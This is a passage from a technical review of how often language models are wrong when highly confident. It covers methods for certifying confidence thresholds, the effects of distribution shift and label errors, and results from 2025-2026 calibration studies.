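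Suppose 8 of the 400 answer keys in the tail of the example evaluation are wrong. In four cases, the model is right but the test counts an error. In the other four, the model gives the same wrong answer as the key and the test counts it as right. The true number of errors is still 40, but reviewers who check only the apparent errors will reduce the count to 36.

To avoid the bias, reviewers can check all 40 apparent errors plus a random quarter of the 360 answers marked right, and count each error they find in the second group four times. They shouldn't know what the model answered or which group a question came from, since a confident answer might sway them. If the test compares several models, reviewers should check them all the same way, because otherwise the model whose errors get the most scrutiny gains the most corrections.

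Reviewers also miss some flaws, so more reviews are needed. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) calculates that if reviewers catch only half the flaws, showing a flaw rate below 5% takes 119 clean reviews, about twice as many as with perfect reviewers. By the same reasoning, showing that at most 1% of answer keys are wrong takes about 600 clean reviews instead of 299.

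### Certifying a threshold

So far the threshold has been fixed in advance. Often a developer wants to know how low it can go while keeping the error rate among accepted answers within a target. As Brom's results showed, simply choosing the lowest threshold that meets the target on a test is unreliable, because the search favours lucky thresholds. Certification corrects for this in five steps:

1. Choose the target error rate, the accepted risk of a false certificate and a list of candidate thresholds, all before seeing any results.
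2. Collect held-out answers with known outcomes, which played no part in training the model or adjusting its confidence.
3. Start at the highest threshold, count the answers and errors above it, and compute the exact upper bound on the error rate.
4. If the bound is within the target, move to the next lower threshold and repeat. Stop at the first failure.
5. Use the lowest threshold that passed. If none did, accept no answers automatically.

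Because the thresholds are tested in a fixed order, the accepted risk doesn't have to be divided among them. The procedure can certify a threshold whose true error rate exceeds the target only if the first such threshold in the list passes its test, and the chance of that is at most the accepted risk.

*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) uses this procedure for models that judge other models' answers, starting from 0.99. A certificate is valid whatever the order of testing, but the order can determine whether the procedure issues one. In the example evaluation, with a target of 10% and an accepted risk of 5%, the bound at 0.99 is 12.8%, so the procedure stops and certifies nothing. At 0.9 the bound would have been 7.8%, which is within the target.

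*I-CALM* (2026) avoids this problem by starting from several thresholds and dividing the accepted risk among them. With starting thresholds of 0.99 and 0.9, each with a risk of 2.5%, the bound at 0.9 is 8.0%, which passes. At 0.8 the measured error rate is already 11.7%, so the certified threshold is 0.9. The certificate is correct, but it covers only the average error rate for all answers above 0.9, not the error rate for the 400 answers at 0.995.

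### Tests on language models

Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, studied confidence thresholds with and without certification. They had decision models choose the user's intent from 59 options for voice-assistant requests in 51 languages. In one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, they used 83 requests per language to find the lowest threshold with an error rate of at most 5%, then tested it on 67 others. In the test, the error rate stayed at or below 5% in 34 of the 51 languages.

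We can't conclude much from that result about individual languages. Most of the 17 failures had three or four errors in 50 to 58 accepted answers, and only Norwegian, with 9 errors in 58, had a 95% interval entirely above 5%. The successes are just as uncertain, since even 50 accepted answers with no errors would give an upper bound of 5.8%. When Yao and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 random splits, the thresholds exceeded the error budget 47% of the time. We should expect this from a method that pushes the measured error rate as close to the limit as it can.

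With certification, none of the 51 languages got a threshold. Yao and colleagues accepted a 10% risk of a false certificate, so the first test at 0.99 needed 45 answers without an error. No language had more than 26 answers at that level. A larger experiment with 1,000 requests per language shows how the chance of getting a certificate depends on the number of labelled requests:

| Labelled requests per language | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider | GPT-6 Luna |
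|---|---|---|---|
| 83 | 0.2% | 4% | 0% |
| 150 | 30% | 27% | 2% |
| 300 | 63% | 55% | 11% |
| 500 | 87% | 78% | 18% |

Adding 1.00 to the top of the list of thresholds reduced the first two columns to zero. These two models never return a probability of 1, so the first test had no answers to count and the procedure stopped there.

Requiring a certificate can also greatly reduce the share of requests a model handles. With 500 labelled requests, the certified thresholds let GPT-6 Luna handle 24% of requests in English and an average of 6% in the other languages, counting each failed certification as zero. A fixed threshold of 0.9 let it handle 59% in English, with an error rate of 5.1%.

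Small models do worse. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested 11 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on school science questions (ARC-Challenge) and questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). With 200 labelled questions per test, only 3 of the 22 combinations of model and test received a certificate for an error rate of at most 20%, and none received one for 10%.

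| Certified at 20% | Answers accepted | Error rate on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, science | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, misconceptions | 43.6% | 14.2% |

Qwen2.5-14B's error rate on the science questions was below 10%, so its failure at the stricter target seems to come from the small test rather than the model. More data wouldn't help the weakest models. Platt scaling reduced the ECE of Qwen2.5-0.5B on the science questions to 2.2 points, but the model was right only 33.7% of the time and its confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Shen proves that this kind of recalibration can't change which sets of answers a threshold can select, so it can't create a reliable group if no threshold could select one before.

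How a procedure searches for a threshold also matters. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, tested seven models on everyday reasoning questions. At a target error rate of 5%, the exact bound gave no threshold for Vicuna-7B in any of 100 random splits, and none for Vicuna-13B in 86. In the other 14 splits, Vicuna-13B's accepted answers were wrong 5.5% of the time on average, above the target. The paper's guarantee doesn't cover the algorithm it lists, because the proof is for a procedure that divides the accepted risk among the thresholds, while the listed algorithm tests every threshold at the full risk and doesn't stop at the first failure.

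Long answers add another difficulty because each one contains many claims. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) choose a confidence threshold for individual claims and replace those below it with vaguer ones. The error rate among claims was close to the target on average but varied between runs. Each run used 30% of the prompts to set the threshold, about 55 for one dataset and 23 for the other. Those prompts yield many more claims, but claims from the same biography are probably not independent, so they carry less information than the same number of separate questions.

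### When the questions change

A certificate assumes that future questions are random draws from the same population as the test questions, and that the model, the prompt and the source of confidence stay the same. A small change in the population can greatly change the error rate among confident answers. Suppose a model gets 0.2% of its confident answers wrong. If a new topic then makes up 2% of those answers, and the model gets half of the answers on that topic wrong, the error rate rises sixfold, to 1.2%.

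In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) chose a threshold for a small model, Qwen3-4B, using equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions and a target error rate of 10%. When hard questions made up half of the new test, the error rate exceeded the target in 47% of trials. Using a separate threshold for each level of difficulty reduced that share to zero.

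Even when the questions didn't change, the error rate with the single threshold exceeded the 10% target in 11% of trials, although the accepted risk was 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small number of labelled questions. Other possible causes are that the search covers 100 thresholds without a correction, and that each trial measures the error rate on a finite test, so the measured rate can exceed 10% by chance when the true rate doesn't.

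Changing the prompt can raise the error rate more than changing the questions does. A threshold chosen with the default prompt gave an error rate of 20.3%, twice the target, when a new prompt asked the model to reason step by step. A prompt in formal language had almost no effect. Choosing a new threshold for the reasoning prompt lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but the share of questions answered fell from 67% to 36%.

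Thresholds also transfer poorly between topics and languages. Shen applied thresholds from the science questions to the questions about misconceptions, and all five models in this comparison exceeded the 20% target, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Yao and colleagues applied the threshold fitted to English requests to all 51 languages, and 12 exceeded the 5% limit. On a second task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, all 15 languages, including English, exceeded the limit.

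Users can also change the mix of requests, for instance by asking for things a system wasn't meant to do. In one of Priye and colleagues' experiments, such requests rose to 30% of the total, and accuracy among accepted answers fell to 75%, below the 90% target. Giving these requests more weight when choosing the threshold raised accuracy to 93.5%, but the system then handled only 45.5% of requests.

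Reweighting can't help when the questions stay the same but the right answers change. This can happen with clinical rules, as Epstein notes that Australian policy changes every year. A model may remain just as confident in last year's rule after the rule changes. Detecting such a change requires new labels, and small changes are hard to detect even then. With 2,000 monitoring checks, Priye and colleagues detected a 2.5% shift in only 11.3% of cases.

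Wrong labels among the held-out answers are less dangerous, at least when they are random. With a target of 10%, Qwen3-4B answered 85% of questions when the labels were correct, 57% when Salem and colleagues flipped 5% of them, and 8.5% when they flipped 10%. The extra apparent errors made the certificate harder to get, so the system answered fewer questions.

### Searching for confident errors

Random questions are a slow way to find confident errors. If one confident answer in 1,000 is wrong, a reviewer has to read 1,000 of them on average to find an error. Reviewers can search much faster by writing trick questions, rewording questions the model got right, or reading only the confident answers that differ from another model's. If one in five of the confident answers they check this way is wrong, they have to read only five on average to find an error.

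But that 20% is the error rate among answers chosen because they looked suspicious, so it doesn't measure how often users will see a confident error. In the medical test, for example, GPT-6 Sol got roughly 64% of the trick questions wrong and about 5% of the others. If trick questions had made up a twentieth of the test instead of a fifth, its overall error rate would have been about 8% instead of 17%.

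A search that finds no errors doesn't give an error rate for ordinary use either. The upper bound of 0.14% from 2,100 harmless responses applies only to prompts like those in the set. Ordinary users may not trigger errors that the searchers found, or may trigger others that the searchers didn't think of.

A search for errors can still support a claim about the error rate if it starts from a random sample. Suppose reviewers draw 100,000 confident answers at random, use any method to pick out suspicious ones, and confirm 300 errors. Then at least 0.3% of the sample is wrong. This result sets no upper limit on the error rate, because the reviewers may have missed many more errors.

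To set an upper limit on the error rate, reviewers also have to sample the answers that the search did not flag. Suppose an automatic check flags 5% of confident answers, and 10% of a random sample of these are wrong. The flagged answers then contribute 0.5 percentage points to the overall error rate. If 598 random unflagged answers contain no errors, the unflagged answers contribute at most another 0.5 points. The search helps reviewers locate half a point of error, but they still need as large a random sample as before to limit the rest.

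The sample can be smaller only if something other than testing rules out errors in part of the population. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates the reduction for software. Showing by tests alone that a program fails at most once in a billion runs takes about three billion runs without a failure. If a mathematical proof rules out failures on all but 1% of the inputs, about 30 million failure-free runs on the remaining inputs are enough. The same reduction is possible for a model's answers where a computer can check them, as in formal mathematics, but a medical or legal answer rarely comes with such a proof.

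## What tests of language models have found at high confidence

Few tests of language models report results for the most confident answers separately, and those that do often have only a few dozen such answers per model. Reported error rates at confidence of about 0.9 and above range from below 1% to more than 30%. Differences between models and questions explain much of this range, but some of the highest rates come from tests that misread a model's confidence or marked correct answers as wrong.

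### Models of late 2026

The satellite-imagery test *EarthRecord* (November 2026) covers several of the newest models. These are the results for runs with a stated confidence of at least 0.9, on 226 questions:

| Model | Share of runs at 0.9 or higher | Error rate among them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 54.6% | 2.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 45.4% | 1.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 41.3% | 3.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 36.5% | 0.5% |
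| GPT-6 Luna | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.8% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.7% | 0% |

A calibrated model would be wrong on at most 10% of these runs, so GPT-6 Luna was overconfident. Its averages don't reveal this because its mean confidence was close to its accuracy. Mean confidence was 0.78 and accuracy 79.2% on questions that agents could answer by computation, compared with 0.55 and 51.4% on questions that required a map. The two Claude models made no confident errors, but they were so rarely this confident that the result is weak evidence of their reliability.

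GPT-6 Sol's 3.6% is much better than its result in the medical test from the first section, where it was wrong on 14.1% of the answers it gave with a confidence of 0.9 or higher. That test included many trick questions.

In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), also from November, models tried to name the author of a text and stated their confidence. The study reports the share of all answers that named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence. This joint rate was 0.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, 0.4% for Claude Opus 5.5, 1.3% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 3.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 5.1% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek's mean confidence was 43%, but it was right 5% of the time.

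Fable's low rate is partly due to underconfidence, since its mean confidence of 17.5% was well below its accuracy of 27.0%. But underconfidence doesn't explain the whole difference, because Fable was also more accurate when its confidence was at least 25%. Fable gave 25.0% of its answers at that level and Carbon gave 28.7%, but 86.6% of Fable's were right, compared with 52.8% of Carbon's.

Other recent tests report only averages, which don't show how often a model is wrong when it is nearly certain. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (October 2026) found that all eight models it tested on MMMU-Pro, a set of questions with images, were overconfident on average. The gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from 10.1 points for Claude Sonnet 5 to 59.6 points for the worst-calibrated model. In July, ffrench-Constant and colleagues reported Brier scores from 0.103 for Claude Opus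 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, September 2026) gives the most detailed recent counts. Six models each answered 41 questions about financial documents three times and stated their confidence from 0 to 100. In the "clean" condition, they received only the documents that contained the answer. In the "buried" condition, they had to search a whole folder. The table covers answers with a confidence of 90 or more.

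| Model | Clean: errors / answers | Promised errors | Buried: errors / answers | Promised errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 5 / 97 | 5.3 | 9 / 81 | 5.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 7 / 98 | 5.1 | 7 / 85 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 5 / 105 | 5.9 | 5 / 76 | 4.6 |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 15 / 104 | 2.5 | 22 / 101 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21 / 123 | 1.8 | 22 / 118 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 / 122 | 0.1 | 21 / 103 | 1.0 |

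The first three models made about as many errors as their confidence implied, while the other three made at least six times as many. GPT-5.6 Sol gave every answer in the clean condition a confidence of 90 or more, so its confidence did not help identify the 21 errors.

These counts overstate the problem because the automatic grader marked some right answers wrong. For example, it could reject "$8.4M" when the key had "$8.4 million". When Sánchez regraded the answers, adding only equivalences of this kind, 46 of the 282 errors at all confidence levels were right answers. The grader also marked answers to one question against a detail that the question never asked for. Each model answered every question three times, so one faulty question can add three errors to a model's count, and Fable 5 had only five errors in the clean condition.

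In the buried condition, 72% of wrong answers had a confidence of at least 80. A provisional regrading lowered this to about 50%. Sánchez concludes that many confident errors remain however the answers are scored, but that their exact share depends on the grader.

### When the number means something else

In December 2025, Nel published KalshiBench, which tested five models' forecasts of 300 events that took place after their training data ended. Among answers given with more than 90% confidence, the error rate was 14.7% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 20.8% for Claude Opus 4.5, 27.7% for GPT-5.2, 31.1% for Kimi-K2 and 32.4% for Qwen3-235B. A second table in the paper seems to give much worse results, with GPT-5.2 right on 33.7% of the answers in its top confidence bin (see the section on thresholds).

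The prompt probably caused this discrepancy. Models had to answer "yes" or "no" and then give the probability that the answer was "yes", so a model that was 95% sure of "no" should have reported 5. A model that followed this instruction should have given about as many numbers below 50 as "no" answers.

| Model | Answers of "no" | Numbers below 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 |
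| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 |

Judging from the published counts, Opus 4.5 evidently did what the prompt asked, GPT-5.2 almost certainly reported its confidence in its own answer instead, and the other three models seem to have mixed the two. Because the second table seems to treat every number as the chance of "yes", many of the apparent errors in GPT-5.2's top bin were probably correct forecasts of "no".

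The mistake also affects the calibration errors. Nel reports an ECE of 12.0 points for Opus 4.5 and 39.5 for GPT-5.2, and MCEs from 24.6 points for Opus 4.5 to 63.0 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Nel concludes that extended reasoning makes calibration worse, but these differences mostly reflect which model followed the prompt. GPT-5.2's mean confidence in its answers was 80.1%, and its accuracy was 65.3%. This 14.8-point gap is much larger than Opus 4.5's gap of 4.5 points but slightly smaller than Qwen3's.

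The error rates for answers given with over 90% confidence avoid most of this problem, because they appear to count a 5% chance of "yes" as 95% confidence in "no". However, they are based on few answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave at most 49 answers at this level, and the only fraction that fits its error rate of 14.7% is 5 errors in 34 answers. The exact 95% interval for that rate runs from about 5% to 31%, so DeepSeek may be no more reliable than most of the other models.

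Opus 4.5, the most accurate model, has only 20 answers in its top bin, all of them confident forecasts of "yes". Its mean confidence in them was 94.6%, but only 14 of the 20 events happened, an error rate of 30% (interval 12% to 54%). It also gave 36 events a chance of about 10% or less, and seven of them happened. Across these 56 confident forecasts it made 13 errors, when its confidence implied about three. Opus 4.5 was clearly overconfident, but its true error rate on such forecasts could be anywhere from 13% to 36%.

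*Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (Cacioli, April 2026) inferred confidence from models' choices instead of asking for numbers. Twenty models answered 524 questions and chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer and whether to bet on it, which gave four levels of confidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 92.7% of all questions and 98.7% of the 30% it was most confident about. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 92.4% overall to 96.8% on its most confident 30%, while DeepSeek-R1's fell from 85.3% to 55.1%. On its most confident 10%, DeepSeek-R1 was right only 11.3% of the time.

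DeepSeek-R1 kept 18.1% of its answers, and only a quarter of those were right. Of the answers it withdrew, 98.6% were right. A model that couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones couldn't produce this pattern. If we reversed its choices, they would separate right answers from wrong ones better than any other model's choices did. DeepSeek-R1, or the software that read its replies, therefore probably swapped the meanings of the options on many questions, though the published results can't confirm this. Either way, a system that showed users only the answers this model kept would show mostly wrong ones.

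With only four levels, many answers tie, which also makes "the most confident 30%" ambiguous. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 96.6% of its answers, and its accuracy was about 94% both on those it kept and on those it withdrew. For a model like this, the tie-breaking method largely determines which answers count as the most confident.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (May 2026) avoids the problem of wrong answer keys because a computer checked every answer. Each of 24 models tried to fill gaps in 200 proofs and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. Most had their largest calibration errors at levels 4 and 5. Grok-3, Llama-3.1-405B and Mistral's Magistral were typically off by 70 to 90 points and solved only 1% to 4% of the problems.

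Some models also gave high confidence when they wrongly reported that a gap couldn't be filled. DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1 each did this for more than 150 gaps, with a median confidence of 4. Their explanations often cited the complexity of the problem, which isn't evidence that it has no solution.

The best models did much better at the top level. The gap between confidence and accuracy at level 5 was under 1 point for GPT-5.2, 5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Accuracy doesn't explain this order, since Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 82% of the problems, GPT-5.2 61% and Opus 4.5 41%. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also had gaps of 50 and 75 points at other levels, so MCE would have hidden how well GPT-5.2 did near certainty.

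The good result for GPT-5.2 depends on how the researchers converted the ratings into probabilities. They defined level 5 as perfect confidence but assigned it a probability of 0.95. GPT-5.2 was wrong on about 4% to 6% of its level 5 answers, close to the 5% error rate that 0.95 implies. If they had assigned level 5 a probability of 0.99, the same error rate would have been four to six times the implied 1%.

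### Questions that draw confident errors

*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (August 2026) tested three chatbots on 60 cases in Indian contract law. The chatbots rated their confidence from 1 to 10, and the study counted errors with a rating of 9 or 10.

| Chatbot | Correct | Confident errors | Joint rate | Possible conditional rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 53 | 4 of 7 errors | 6.7% | 7–10% |
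| Perplexity | 46 | 9 of 14 errors | 15.0% | 15–39% |
| Meta AI | 41 | 19 of 19 errors | 31.7% | 32–59% |

The study doesn't give the number of answers rated 9 or 10, but a minimum can be calculated from the mean ratings. ChatGPT's mean was 9.4, so if the ratings were whole numbers, at least 41 of its 60 answers must have been rated 9 or 10. Its conditional error rate was therefore between 4/60 and 4/41. The last column gives the corresponding range for each chatbot.

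Ten of the cases tested a 2018 amendment that made it easier to enforce a contract in court. In one, a buyer hired someone else to complete a deal without giving the seller notice. The law requires at least 30 days' written notice, but Perplexity invented a seven-day period. In another, Meta AI rated its confidence 10 out of 10 on a question that was still unsettled because India's Supreme Court had recalled its earlier ruling.

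The study suggests that the chatbots were trained on too many older judgments. All three did worst on these ten cases, but the amendment can't explain most of the confident errors. Meta AI, for example, made 14 of its 19 confident errors on ordinary contract law. The prompt may also have contributed, since it told the chatbots to act as a senior judge and give a definitive verdict.

Questions with a false premise are another source of confident errors. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (August 2026) tested a small language model that runs on users' own devices. On ordinary factual questions, its confidence stayed near 100% almost regardless of its accuracy. It confidently made up answers to 69.1% of 110 questions with a false premise, such as a question about something that doesn't exist. The rate was more than 40 percentage points lower for Gemma, a comparable small model. The on-device model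 refused only 0.7% of 150 answerable questions.

In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), from October, decision models judged whether other models' texts contained false or unsupported statements. For every decision model, the accuracy at a given confidence depended on the kind of false statement. A confidence threshold that works for contradictions, for example, may let through too many errors of another kind.

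The same study found that GPT-6 Sol made more errors in the highest confidence bin than in any other, while a model called clef made only 10% of its errors at a confidence of 0.9 or higher. Reviewing only low-confidence verdicts would therefore miss many of Sol's mistakes, though the distribution of errors alone doesn't show that Sol was overconfident.

### Wrong answers to questions a model can answer

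Models make some confident errors because they have learned something false or never learned the truth. Two papers led by researchers at the Technion in Israel looked for confident errors on questions that a model can answer correctly.

In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) first tested which facts three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters knew. Each model answered each trivia question six times, once with its most likely answer and five times with some randomness. The researchers counted a fact as known if all six answers were right and as unknown if none were. The models knew about 66% of the answers in one question set and about 32% in the other. Few questions got a mix of right and wrong answers.

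The researchers then asked the known questions again with different introductions. Some introductions told the model to be accurate, some added a persona, and one described two students who only needed to pass a test. The models got between 4% and 14% of these questions wrong. For instance, Llama-3.1-8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" when told to be truthful.

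Six right answers don't prove that the knowledge is still available when the model gets the question wrong. The researchers therefore tried to bring it out by changing the model's internal activity, a method known as steering:

1. They recorded the activity in selected parts of the model as it finished right answers and wrong ones.
2. They averaged each set and subtracted the average for wrong answers from the average for right ones.
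3. They added a multiple of this difference to the model's activity while it answered new questions.

Steering adds no facts, so it should help mainly when the model already has the right answer. It corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions and 5% to 7% of those on unknown ones. The difference supports the classification. But most errors on known questions remained, so the test can't confirm that the model knew the answer in any particular case.

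The earlier paper *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the difference between that probability and the next most likely token's, and semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies when the model answers repeatedly. For each measure, the researchers chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Certainty was above the threshold in 10% to 40% of errors on known questions, compared with 9% to 43% in *HACK*.

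"Certain" has a weaker meaning here than in the other tests. For one version of Mistral-7B, the threshold was a probability of only 0.5, and about 20% of the errors were above it. But for the version trained to follow instructions, about 20% of the errors had a probability of at least 0.9. This training seems to have made the model's errors more confident. A 27-billion-parameter model did no better than a related 9-billion-parameter model.

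These percentages are shares of errors, so they can look alarming even when the errors are rare. If a model gets the wrong answer on 5% of the questions it has the knowledge to answer, and 20% of those errors are made with high certainty, it makes a confident error on 1% of those questions.

Confident errors recur on the same questions more often than chance would predict. Simhi and colleagues compared the confident errors that Mistral-7B made with two different introductions. Of the questions that produced such an error with either introduction, 28% did so with both. For random selections of the model's errors, the overlap was 5%.

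High-confidence errors show few signs of uncertainty, so methods that look for such signs to prevent false answers can miss them. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues introduced the CM-Score (for "certainty misalignment") to measure how well a method handles these errors alone. Some methods that worked well on average failed disproportionately on them. The researchers also trained a detector on the model's internal activity, using examples of these errors, and it did modestly better than the general methods, by 1% to 5%. The models were small by the standards of 2026.

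### Errors that several models share

Comparing two models' answers can also reveal confident errors, but not errors the models share. Ding (July 2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 of them, and on 10 of those 15 they chose the same wrong option. About five such matches would be expected by chance. When asked repeatedly, GPT-4.1 chose the shared wrong option about 85% of the time on average, and the Claude models about 78%, so repeating the question wouldn't have exposed these errors either.

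Some of these errors may be mistakes in the answer key. All four models were marked wrong on six questions, including one where the key was B and every model chose D. Such mistakes can change results substantially. In the financial documents test, a majority of the models failed 47% of the questions that at least one model got wrong in the buried condition. This fell to 14% after the provisional regrading.

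### Why the rates can't be ranked

These tests show that high confidence is often a useful signal, but users can seldom take it at face value. In most tests that compared several models, some were close to calibrated at the highest confidence levels or made few confident errors, while others were wrong far more often than their confidence implied. Newer models aren't reliably better. GPT-6 Luna was wrong on about a fifth of its most confident runs in November 2026, a rate similar to Claude Opus 4.5's in the forecasting test a year earlier.

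But the tests give no basis for ranking models across them, because they measure different things:

| Questions | Date | What counts as confident | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | November 2026 | Stated confidence of 0.9 or more | Errors among confident answers |
| Authorship | November 2026 | Stated confidence of 80% or more | Confident errors among all answers |
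| Judging false statements | October 2026 | Returned probability of 0.9 or more | Confident errors among all errors |
| Financial documents | September 2026 | Stated confidence of 90 or more | Errors among confident answers |
| Indian contract law | August 2026 | Rating of 9 or 10 out of 10 | Confident errors among all cases |
| Gaps in proofs | May 2026 | Level 5 of 5 | Distance of accuracy from 95% |
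| Keeping or withdrawing | April 2026 | Top 10% or 30% of answers | Accuracy among confident answers |
| Forecasts | December 2025 | Stated confidence above 90% | Errors among confident answers |
| Trivia the model knows | 2025 | Above a fitted threshold | Confident errors among errors on known questions |

Even rows with the same measure aren't comparable, because the questions differ in difficulty. GPT-5.2 was wrong on 27.7% of its most confident forecasts, 7% to 10% of its most confident legal answers and about 5% of its most confident proofs. Nobody can predict with certainty whether an event will happen, while a model can check a proof line by line before it reports its confidence. The model's settings and confidence scale also differed from test to test. Comparing one of these figures with another model's result from a different test would mostly show differences between the tests.

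Comparisons within one test are safer, because the models answer the same questions in the same format, although differences in coverage still matter.

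## The case for giving confident errors the most weight

The expected harm of a wrong answer is the chance that someone accepts it, times the chance that no later check catches it, times the damage it then does. The case for giving confident errors the most weight is that the first two factors rise with confidence and the damage is large in safety-critical work. This argument assumes that people and programs rely more on confident answers, that reviewers spend their time on doubtful ones, that other easy-to-check warning signs often miss confident errors, and that one accepted error can do more harm than many needless reviews.

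If all four hold, a confident error does more harm on average than a doubtful one. But confident errors could still do less harm in total if there are far fewer of them.

### People and programs rely more on confident answers

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested reliance with hard geography questions. Participants saw each question and only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", without the answer itself. They then chose between relying on the AI and looking up the answer. For each of French, German and Japanese, 45 bilingual people did the task in that language and in English. When the wording expressed near-certainty, participants relied on the AI 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. They relied less on hedged replies and most on plain statements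 with no expression of confidence, so in practice a reply without a hedge counts as a confident one.

Rathi and colleagues multiply these rates by the share of strongly worded answers that are wrong, which for OpenAI's GPT-4o was 11.3% in English and 14.9% in Japanese. The result is the chance that a strongly worded answer is wrong and someone relies on it: 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. The calculation assumes that people rely on right and wrong answers equally often. That assumption is reasonable when people can't see the answer, but someone who knows a little about the topic would reject some of the wrong ones.

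Two other studies support this. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people making high-stakes decisions relied on the AI significantly more when they could see its confidence level. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high. This effect was statistically clear (a partial eta squared of 0.12) but small in absolute terms, about 5.9 versus 5.6 on a seven-point scale.

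Not every experiment finds an effect. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports an experiment in which 192 people answered difficult medical questions with help from a language model. Those who saw one uncertainty score per answer agreed with the model 65.7% of the time, compared with 67.4% for those who saw none, and both groups accepted about half of the wrong answers. But the experiment balanced high and low scores, so people who saw them could have trusted the high-scoring answers more and the low-scoring ones less without changing the average.

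*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite effect. The study gave 373 people the verdicts of a fictitious AI lie detector, on a scale from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true), and asked for their own judgments on the same scale. The more confident the detector was, the further people moved away from its verdict. Part of this effect is built into the measure, because someone who always answers −20 is 25 points from a verdict of −45 but only 15 from one of −5, and agrees with both. When the researchers ignored the direction of the difference, it grew with confidence only for accusations of lying, and not for verdicts of truthfulness. People seem reluctant to call someone a liar based on a machine's verdict. This is an exception to the premise, but probably a narrow one.

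*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which stated confidence changed what people believed about an AI's answers, but the accuracy they had observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted the answers. In the example evaluation, a user who learned the outcome of every answer given at 0.995 would soon notice that one in ten was wrong, but many users never learn the outcomes.

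Programs follow confidence more strictly than people do. A system with a confidence threshold of 0.9 accepts every answer above it and none below. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models also use their own confidence this way. The researchers gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without the option to decline and then with it. The models' confidence in the first round predicted which questions they would decline in the second, with effects about ten times as large as those of the alternative explanations.

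To test whether confidence affects how often a model declines to answer, Kumaran and colleagues steered Google's Gemma 3 27B, as Simhi and colleagues did with smaller models, but using the difference in activity between 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions. The model declined less often when steered towards high confidence and more often when steered towards low confidence. A model therefore tends to give a confident wrong answer rather than decline.

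### Review goes to the doubtful answers

Suppose a perfect reviewer checks every answer in the example evaluation whose confidence is below some cutoff.

| Cutoff for review | Reviews | Errors caught | Errors missed | Share of missed errors at 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5,000 | 1,565 | 586 | 7% |
| 0.9 | 8,000 | 2,015 | 136 | 29% |
| 0.99 | 9,600 | 2,111 | 40 | 100% |

With a cutoff of 0.99, the reviewer catches 2,111 of the 2,151 errors. The remaining 40, which were 1.9% of the errors before the review, are all answers to which the model assigned near-certain confidence.

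Reviewing the least confident answers first also puts the reviews in the wrong order. If the reviewer has checked everything below 0.9 and has time for 400 more answers, the next ones to check are those at 0.95. Checking 400 of these finds about 24 errors, while the 400 answers at 0.995 contain 40 errors.

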